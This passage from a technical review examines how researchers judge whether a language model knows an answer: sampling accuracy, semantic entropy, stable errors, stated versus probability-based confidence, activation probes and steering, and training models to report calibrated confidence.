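| Is the most frequent of many sampled answers correct? | Usually yes | Known |
| Sampling accuracy, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.30 | Unknown |
| Is at least one of ten sampled answers correct? | Yes, with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97 | Known |

In the second row, "Boston" wins reliably only with a fairly large number of samples. If the scattered answers hardly ever repeat, "Boston" is the single most common answer in about 48% of sets of ten samples and ties for first in another 19%. With 100 samples, it wins more than 95% of the time. Sampling agreement is only 0.15 here, half the sampling accuracy, because few samples match the greedy answer.

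For 17% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues put to PaLM 2-S, the greedy answer was wrong with all ten prompts but at least one sampled answer was right. One such question asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", while the samples included "Musician" and the correct "Journalist". These questions may not resemble the "Boston" case, because even a correct answer with a probability of only 0.02 would appear at least once in 160 samples about 96% of the time.

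### Semantic entropy

To find the most frequent answer, a researcher has to decide which answers are the same. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with one meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The researcher samples several answers to a question, puts answers with the same meaning into one group, and computes the entropy of the groups. The formula is the same as in *R-Tuning*, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, but pⱼ is now the share of answers in group j. (Some versions use the model's probabilities instead of counts.) If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the result is

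−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Without the grouping step, differences in wording would count as uncertainty. If the group of 7 contained four phrasings, used 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, the entropy of the raw strings would be about 1.70 nats.

The formula for semantic entropy uses the sizes of the groups but not which group is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Its sampling accuracy is 0.7 and its semantic entropy is 0.80. If the counts for "Canberra" and "Sydney" are swapped, accuracy falls to 0.2 but entropy stays the same. Any threshold on entropy therefore gives both cases the same label, while a threshold of 0.5 on accuracy separates them.

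The number also depends on the version of the formula. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that averages −ln pⱼ over the groups without weighting each group by its size. For groups of 7, 2 and 1, this gives about 1.42. A threshold fitted to one version therefore doesn't work for the other.

### Stable errors

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, describe the reasoning behind taking a majority vote over samples. If the model can find the correct answer, separate attempts should converge on it, while wrong answers should vary more. The assumption about wrong answers fails for stable errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

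Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, produced many such errors with words that a document defines in its own way. One contract in their data uses "Trademarks" only for the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks but doesn't indicate that the word has a narrow meaning. A model that sees this clause without the definition is likely to apply the usual meaning.

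For their main test of repeated answers, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The vocabularies mixed common words given new meanings, made-up words, and terms that kept their usual meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each of 761 four-option questions without seeing the definitions, once with greedy decoding and ten times at a temperature of 1.0.

| Kind of word | Greedy answer wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Majority of samples still wrong |
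|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Invented word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |
| All | 229 of 761 | 93 (41%) | 142 (62%) |

Voting corrected 38% of the greedy errors. The net benefit may be smaller, since the table leaves out any correct greedy answers that voting would have replaced with wrong ones.

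Wu and Xiao then measured how well three signals ranked wrong answers above right ones on 456 of these questions. The AUROC was 0.616 for both disagreement among the samples and the entropy of the votes, and 0.617 for low stated confidence. For redefined common words, the first two fell to 0.557 and stated confidence fell to 0.463, slightly below chance. The entropy here is over votes for four fixed options, which is narrower than semantic entropy over free answers, but both are 0 when all ten samples give the same wrong answer.

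The model lacked the information it needed. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when the prompt included the source's definition, but reached only 71% when the prompt instead included an explanation of the term that the model had written from general knowledge. The model probably gave consistent answers on the redefined words because it strongly associates them with their usual meanings.

Language models wrote the questions and most of the answer keys, and some are bad. One of the two authors checked 27 questions from all four datasets, mostly chosen because two other models had disagreed about them, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 left the count of stable errors at 93 of 229, but this is a weak check because only one of the 14 came from the invented vocabularies dataset. In a separate screening of 20 questions from the invented vocabularies, two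 models both supported the stored answer on 18.

A second model would not necessarily expose these errors. On the 456 shared questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of those that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed. If the two models' errors were independent, this share would be about 29%.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions for which a model's greedy answer and five sampled answers were all correct. When they asked the same questions with a different introduction, some of the answers became wrong. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contained a few deliberate typos.

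For these errors, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. Like Zhao and colleagues, they chose thresholds that minimize misclassifications, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

That share is not very informative on its own, because some errors will always land on the wrong side of a threshold if right and wrong answers have overlapping scores. Stronger evidence is that the same questions kept producing confident errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by token probability, 27% of the questions that had a confident error under at least one introduction had one under both. The overlap was under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

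Sampling agreement cannot distinguish these errors, which a different prompt can correct, from the ones about missing definitions, which call for extra information.

### Lucky guesses

Accuracy can also be high when agreement is low. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, meaning one that can be divided by a smaller whole number other than 1. Of the 100 numbers, 74 are composite, so a model that picks at random is right about three-quarters of the time. Its sampling accuracy is well above 0.5, so the label is "known".

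Agreement between samples gives the opposite label. Ten random picks are all different about 63% of the time, and their semantic entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. That high entropy is consistent with guessing, but entropy is a poor guide to knowledge when a question has many correct answers. A model that knows exactly which numbers are composite might also name ten different ones, and its entropy would still be 2.30 nats even though its accuracy would be 1.

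One remedy is to correct accuracy for guessing with the formula used in Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − g)/(1 − g), where g is a guesser's success rate. The random picker then scores about 0, and the model that knows the composites scores 1. For a question with four options, g is 0.25, but for an open question it usually has no obvious value, because it depends on which answers are plausible to the model.

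Lenient criteria are especially easy to pass by guessing. A model that guesses among four options gives at least one right answer in ten samples 94% of the time. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions meets a criterion of six right answers out of six only 1.6% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on a mixture of other questions and then tested it again. It correctly answered 68% of the questions on which its greedy answers had sometimes been right, 14% of those on which only sampled answers had been right, and 2% of those on which it had never been right. A rare correct sample is therefore some evidence of knowledge, but calling all such questions "known" seems generous.

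### How the settings change the label

Temperature affects each criterion differently. Suppose the correct answer is a single token with a probability of 0.45 at T = 1, and two wrong answers have 0.30 and 0.25. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 raises sampling accuracy from 0.45 to 0.57, which changes the question from unknown to known if the threshold is 0.5. If the correct answer instead has a probability of 0.05 at T = 1 and a single wrong answer has 0.95, the same change in temperature lowers the chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples from 40% to 3%.

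In the "Boston" example, a low temperature can reverse the majority vote. At temperature T, the probability of "Boston" is proportional to 0.30^(1/T), and that of each of the three wrong cities to 0.45^(1/T)/3. The two are equal when T is about 0.37. Below that, each wrong city is more probable than "Boston", because temperature is applied to each token separately, and lowering it moves the samples towards the greedy answer rather than the most probable whole answer.

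Researchers sample at different temperatures. Kadavath and colleagues used 1, while Gekhman and colleagues used 0.5. Greedy decoding is also not always available. When Wu and Xiao used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to check their questions, they had to use the provider's default temperature because they could not set it to zero.

For sampling accuracy, taking more samples only reduces the noise. A model that is right 30% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting more than half of ten samples right, but less than a 1% chance with the 30 samples that Kadavath and colleagues used. For criteria that require at least one correct answer, or require every answer to be correct, the number of samples is part of the definition. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 23% chance of giving at least one correct answer in five samples and a 40% chance in ten. A model that is right 90% of the time has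 a 59% chance of getting all five samples right, but only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured the combined effect of such choices. They labelled 1,000 TriviaQA questions for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as always right, never right or in between. They did this under eight configurations, changing one setting at a time from a baseline:

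- the temperature (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5)
- the number of samples (5 or 10)
- the maximum length of an answer (5, 10 or 20 tokens)
- the prompt (two different sets of three solved examples, or no examples)

On average, two configurations gave the same label to 92% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The prompt without examples agreed with the others on only about 80%. If that figure holds for each of its pairings, the remaining configurations agreed with one another on about 97%. About two-thirds of TriviaQA questions were always answered correctly and nearly a third never were, so chance agreement is about 53%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.57.

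These labels may be stable partly because so few questions were near the line. In the full datasets, with six answers per question, the model gave a mix of right and wrong answers to only 3% to 5% of questions. In the PaLM 2-S data, that figure was 40%. The model and the questions were different, but Gekhman and colleagues also collected far more answers per question, 170 across ten prompts, so each question had more chances to get a mixed result. When they used fewer prompts for labelling, the fine-tuned model could answer more of the questions they had labelled as unknown.

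Changing the solved examples in a prompt can change the answer. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, PaLM 2-S gave the correct "Punta Gorda" as its greedy answer after some examples and "Belmopan" after others. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, but with new introductions and one solved example instead of three. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong. This happened even when the introduction asked for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

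Different introductions also affected different questions. Of the questions that went wrong under at least one of two styles of introduction, only 29% to 47% went wrong under both. Zhao and colleagues' labels were similarly unstable when they shuffled answer options, although the answers here are free text. Sampling more answers with one prompt would not reveal this variation.

Exact matching is even stricter when the program also stops the answer after five tokens, which would probably cut off "The capital of Australia is Canberra" before the last word. Kadavath and colleagues put ten solved examples in each TriviaQA prompt so that the model would answer in a format their string comparison could grade. Some of the disagreement in *HACK* over the prompt without examples may therefore come from answer format.

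How often exact matching rejects a correct answer depends on the model. The *HACK* researchers read 40 randomly chosen answers that had failed an exact match and found only one that was essentially correct. Exact matching worked less well in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, especially for instruction-tuned models, which sometimes used a synonym or gave no answer at all. Simhi and colleagues removed apparent errors that contained a synonym of the gold answer, shared more than half its word stems or differed from it by only one or two characters. These and similar filters removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. Simhi and colleagues describe the filters as very harsh, so some of the removed answers were probably wrong.

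Grading errors most distort criteria that require every answer to be correct. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly but varies its wording, and the grader rejects one correct answer in five at random. Measured sampling accuracy is then 0.8, still above a threshold of 0.5, and at least one of ten answers will almost certainly pass. But six answers all pass only 26% of the time, so a rule that requires six out of six would usually not count the question as known.

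## Why does stated confidence differ from how often a model is right?

Many models state nearly the same high confidence for every answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answered 57% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of cases. Its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The entropy of its first-token probabilities reached 0.70 on the same questions.

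Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have the same problem. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two of them on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, with ten sampled answers per question. They also trained an activation probe on TriviaQA and applied it to all four. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

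| Dataset | Answers correct | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Since the model is overconfident, adding its expected calibration error (ECE) to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence, which is about 91% on TriviaQA and 73% on SimpleQA. Accuracy was 66 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, while stated confidence was perhaps 18 points lower.

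If a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer, its calibration depends mostly on how easy the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 if it is right 84% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 7% of the time. On MMLU, Qwen3-14B stated a confidence near 0.9 for almost every answer, and its ECE was only 0.085.

This helps explain why older results look better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.14 for agreement among ten samples. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.02 and 0.08. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.39. Stated confidence also looked better in these comparisons because the alternative was weak. The paper showed that fine-tuning on human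 feedback generally made the output probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated.

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. Llama2-7B-Chat answered only 30% of the questions correctly, but it did not say "uncertain" on 81% of the questions. Its stated confidence matched whether its answers were correct 45% of the time, compared with 73% for a fitted threshold on its token probabilities. But that threshold labelled 88% of the answers uncertain, and labelling every answer uncertain would have matched 70% of the time. Probabilities had a clearer advantage for ChatGPT, matching 67% of the time, compared with 53% for stated confidence and 58% for labelling every answer uncertain.

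Instruction tuning probably raises stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report an average stated confidence of 88% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The version without instruction tuning averaged between 19% and 52%, depending on the dataset and the experiment. On MMLU alone, it averaged 48% in one experiment and 19% in another, so the level depends heavily on the set-up.

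Most of the 2026 measurements come from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The largest models in the studies discussed here are GPT-4o and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both released before 2026. Wu and Xiao tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and also found that stated confidence was weakly related to correctness, but they used questions with hidden definitions. These results don't establish how the strongest models of 2026 behave on ordinary questions.

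### Where the number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when prompted for it, or it might assess an answer while processing it, store the result and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with TriviaQA questions. The model chose its confidence from a list of phrases such as "Almost certain". Its ratings were less extreme than the 4B version's and included both ends of the list, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12.

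The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions for rating confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They computed this list by subtracting the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised the model's confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect there was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before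 the answer.

Steering could add a signal that the model would not normally have at that position. To check this, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into a run on a question with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the prompt's question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not produce these shifts, so disruption from inserting another question's activations cannot explain them.

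In another test, they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other cases, and the rating dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in a single layer, moved the rating part of the way back to its original value.

They then traced the route by blocking attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. They used a shorter prompt for this, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

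| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as for a control token | None |
| Final colon to line break | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Line break to answer | About 20% | 22 to 28 |

Information from the answer reaches the line break first, then passes from there to the final colon in later layers, which is consistent with a stored assessment. But blocking the colon's access to the line break left about four in five ratings unchanged. It had no effect with the original prompt, probably because the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between can carry the same information. Kumaran and colleagues consider stored confidence the dominant route but not the only one, though the blocking results show only that this route exists.

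Most of the results were similar for other datasets, for Qwen 2.5 7B and for the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because the written reasoning also contained information about confidence.

The stored signal is mostly not a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This is a direct reason for the two criteria to disagree. It also fits the weak rank correlations that Ni and colleagues found between stated confidence and token probabilities (0.22 to 0.37 on one dataset). When they sorted the questions into ten groups by probability and averaged each group, the correlation rose to between 0.75 and 0.95, so the two kinds of confidence follow the same broad trend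 but often differ on individual questions.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately (AUROC 0.71) than the average token log-probability did (0.75). The variance in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain may also be unrelated to correctness. Some of it could come from how familiar the topic is, or from a tendency to produce certain phrases.

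### What drives abstention

A confidence signal can predict correctness poorly and still affect what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares a model's stated confidence with the probability of its chosen answer on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The study takes this probability from the model's distribution over the four options, rescaled with a temperature fitted on other questions, and calls it calibrated confidence.

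GPT-4o then received the same questions with a fifth option, abstention, and was told that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It abstained on 57% of them. Calibrated confidence predicted these decisions much better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant outside text or the wording of the question. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Still, calibrated confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.11, where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average abstention rate.

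Stated confidence improved predictions of behaviour in all four models the study analysed, even after the study controlled for calibrated confidence. It was worse than calibrated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence is therefore related to the models' behaviour in a way that its accuracy would not suggest.

In Gemma 3 27B, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstention to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But they built the steering direction by contrasting cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstention with cases where the gap was small, so moving the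 activations along it should change how often the model abstains almost by construction. The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but it does not show that stated confidence affects it.

The models also followed confidence thresholds only loosely. When told to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given percentage, GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose. But when its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Abstention therefore depends on how the model interprets the instruction as well as on its confidence.

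To find a common source for the two kinds of confidence, the researchers fitted linear probes to Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence. When the researchers predicted each measure from the other, adding the activations explained another 27% of the variance in stated confidence and another 45% in calibrated confidence. Once the activations were included, neither measure explained more than an additional 0.3% of the variance in the other.

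The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readouts of one richer internal state. This is plausible, but the R² values could arise without a single representation of confidence. The model computes its option probabilities from the activations at this position, so a probe should be able to recover those probabilities. Thousands of activations can also hold two unrelated signals, and a different probe would find each one.

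The result also seems to conflict with the TriviaQA experiments, where interventions just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. A probe could still decode stated confidence at that point, with an R² of about 0.2, but decodable information need not affect the rating. The tasks also differ, since in multiple choice the model has already read every possible answer by this point, while on TriviaQA it has not yet seen one. When the abstention study applied probes before the options appeared, they explained almost nothing.

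### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Even if a model holds information about how likely it is to be right, its stated confidence could depend on something else. Miao and Ungar tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used different prompts for answering and for rating confidence, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt.

Miao and Ungar used linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. One probe predicted the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, with an R² of 0.55, and another predicted stated confidence, with an R² of 0.85. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that the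 model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't reflect this in its stated confidence.

Perpendicular weights are weak evidence for this. Suppose two activations, x and y, correlate at 0.95 across questions. One probe uses only x, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only y, with weights (0, 1). The weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but the probes' scores still correlate at 0.95. The prompts also end with different text, one asking for a worked solution and the other for a number, so the final activations would differ even if the model assessed the question the same way.

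Miao and Ungar partly answer the objection about weights in an appendix, where they fitted ten directions for each quantity on matched activations. Removing the accuracy directions left the probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its R², while removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. This is better evidence of separation than a single cosine, although the two sets of directions overlapped noticeably in some layers.

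If stated confidence hardly varies with accuracy across questions, good probes for the two will tend to find different directions in the model's activations. To that extent, finding separate directions redescribes the mismatch without identifying its cause.

Miao and Ungar also computed the accuracy and confidence directions by a simpler method, subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when a joint prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for progress on hard problems.

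The two figures come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the difference of 0.89 between them is not a drop within a single layer. The change of sign is better supported, because the similarity was negative in all layers under the joint prompt. Reasoning is unlikely to have caused the change, because the researchers took the activations before the model had written anything, and the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution. The difference must come from the prompt, perhaps from the instruction to solve the problem or from the text at the end.

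Miao and Ungar also used a probe's prediction of accuracy to set how strongly to steer the model's stated confidence on each question. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method is useful for correcting stated confidence, but the corrected values came from the probe, which was trained separately on graded answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the models could have produced those values by themselves.

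### Judging an answer with P(True)

P(True) replaces the stated number with the probability that the model gives to "True" when judging a proposed answer.

Reading P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True", can work better than asking for a number because a probability keeps distinctions that a written reply loses. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.55 for one answer and 0.95 for another, greedy decoding writes "True" both times, but P(True) differs. Written numbers have the same problem. Greedy decoding writes "95" whether "95" has a probability of 0.99 or a probability of 0.6 with the other 0.4 on "50". The averages of these two distributions are about 95 and 77, so some of the clustering of stated confidence near the top may come from writing down only the most probable number.

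Showing the model the answer also changes the task. When a model rates its confidence before answering, as in Miao and Ungar's confidence prompt, it forecasts whether it will succeed. Once the prompt contains "Canberra", the model can check whether that answer fits the question, even if it would rarely have produced it. The experiments on the line break show that the rating uses the answer in this way. A numerical rating can also benefit from this check if the model gives it after the answer.

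Judging whether a particular answer is correct also differs from estimating how often the model is right. In the earlier Australian example, a perfect judge would give "Canberra" a score of 1 and "Sydney" a score of 0. Neither score equals the sampling accuracy of 0.2, but the average score over all 20 sampled answers does. A gap between confidence in one answer and the success rate on the question is therefore not always an error.

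In practice, P(True) is not reliably better. Tian and colleagues compared it with stated confidence for ChatGPT, estimating the probability from repeated samples because they could not read it directly:

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 |
| Number stated after the answer, in a separate turn | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Number stated together with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 |
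| Numbers for four possible answers, stated together | 0.054 | 0.065 |

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the two methods that ask about an existing answer in a separate turn did about equally well, so the choice between "True" and a number made little difference. Asking for several possible answers helped more, perhaps because the model then has to divide its confidence among them. Estimating P(True) from a few samples also loses some of the fine distinctions that are its main advantage.

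P(True) cannot correct a mistake that affects both answering and judging. A model that strongly associates Australia with Sydney may answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital and then judge that answer to be true. GPT-4o's high P(True) for fabrications in Chauhan's test may be another example.

### A failure to report or a lack of access?

A small amount of training might teach a model to express usable information it already has about its accuracy, but training cannot recover information that is missing. Several 2026 experiments taught models to state confidence levels that better matched their accuracy, using targets taken from samples, activations or graded answers.

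The Gemma 3 4B study used sampling accuracy as the training target, though it calls this self-consistency. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence between 5% and 95%. He had registered a plan to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. Training under this plan lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, a result for which the plan required him to stop.

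The filter was probably the cause. It removed 893 questions, most with a target of 5%, and left 1,107, nearly all with a target of 95%. A model trained on these examples can do well by always saying "95%". In an unplanned follow-up, the researcher put the removed questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When the same targets were randomly reassigned to different questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the increase.

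The retrained model gave a stated confidence of either 5% or 95% in almost every case. It was right on 22% of the answers it marked 5% and 77% of those it marked 95%, so the two values are useful for sorting answers but are not graded estimates. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, and the AUROC was only 0.616 on MMLU, which was not used in training.

Xi and colleagues compared several targets in the same training procedure. They sampled answers from a reasoning model and replaced each stated confidence, including any number in the chain of thought, with the target. Then they fine-tuned a version of the model that had not yet had instruction or reasoning training. These are the average ECEs on the three datasets that were not used for training:

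| Target for stated confidence | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new target | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| Sampling accuracy on the question | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| Probe score for the answer | 0.113 | 0.140 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.099 | 0.089 |

When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen without replacing the numbers, its expected calibration error was still 0.522, so the new numbers account for nearly all of the improvement.

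Sampling accuracy was the closer estimate of how often the original model was right on the training questions, but training on probe scores produced better calibration. To find out why, the researchers trained one model on targets that combined the probe's ranking of the answers with the range of values from sampling accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.145, much closer to the result for probe scores than to that for sampling accuracy.

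They suggest that the model can learn to report differences in accuracy that its activations already encode, but has to memorize other differences question by question. If this is right, the gap exists partly because the model does not report some of the information about accuracy that its activations encode, and partly because other information is absent from the state just before the answer, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. This explanation is tentative because the experiment compares targets and does not observe what the model learned.

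Training can also improve a model's final stated confidence without changing the assessment in its written reasoning. ConfTuner, a method that trains only the final confidence, ranked answers slightly better than the probe-trained models on the new datasets. But about 22% of responses also mentioned a confidence in the chain of thought, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for the probe-trained one. A researcher who relies on stated confidence may have to choose between two statements from the same response.

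A model can also learn from rewards alone. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning and gave a model that stated confidence p a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals the true chance q of being right, so the best policy is to state the true chance. The expected reward is then q², so it also rises as the model answers correctly more often.

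After training, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would score about 0.23, which is better than the original model but worse than the trained one. The trained model had therefore learned more than to lower its confidence on every answer.

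Guo and colleagues argue that training sharpened a signal that already existed. Before training, the model mostly stated high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, it stated low confidence for many of the wrong ones, although its internal representations had changed little overall. This supports the view that the model already had the signal but failed to report it, but a small overall change could still include new information about which questions are hard. Training a P(IK) head also raises the question of whether training exposes existing information or adds it.

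A model sometimes seems unable to detect that it is wrong. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders and selected those where the model gave the same wrong answer every time. All the confidence measures they tested stayed high on these questions, averaging between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe averaged 0.67, so even a model that had learned to state the probe's score exactly would, on average, have rated these answers more likely right than wrong.

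## What does a trained "I know" head learn?

Researchers can train an extra output on a model's record of right and wrong answers instead of asking the model how confident it is. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with the P(IK) head. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the head.

Their procedure for trivia questions had four steps:

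1. Put a question to the model after ten solved examples, and sample 30 answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Grade each answer against the gold answer.
3. Turn each grade into a training example that pairs the question with "I know" or "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the whole network, together with the new head, to predict these labels from the last token before the answer.

A question with 20 correct answers appears in the training data 30 times, 20 times with "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln of the probability that the head gives to the label. If the head gives "I know" a probability of p, the total loss for this question is

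L(p) = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p).

The slope, −20/p + 10/(1 − p), is zero at p = 20/30, so the loss is lowest when the head outputs 0.67. The average loss per example is 0.637 there, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.838 at p = 0.9. The 30 yes-or-no labels have the same effect as one soft label equal to the sampling accuracy.

P(IK) is therefore an estimate of sampling accuracy, not a separate definition of knowledge. A well-trained head should give about 0.74 to the request for a composite integer, even if the model is only guessing. When P(IK) and sampling accuracy differ on a question, either the head predicted wrongly or the samples misrepresent how often the model is right.

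Some prediction errors are unavoidable. Suppose the network represents two questions identically, but the model answers one correctly in all 30 samples and the other in only ten. The head has to give both the same score, and the loss is lowest at the average, 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the head labels both as known, but the second question counts as unknown by sampling accuracy, which is only 0.33.

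### Noise in the sampled labels

If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, its measured accuracy over n samples has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). With 30 samples and s = 0.5, the standard error is 0.09, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between about 0.32 and 0.68.

To test the head, Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of its samples were correct, which means at least 16 out of 30. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a question ends up with the wrong label:

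| True success rate | Label it should get | Chance of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Unknown | 10% |
| 0.45 | Unknown | 23% |
| 0.55 | Known | 36% |
| 0.60 | Known | 18% |
| 0.70 | Known | 2% |

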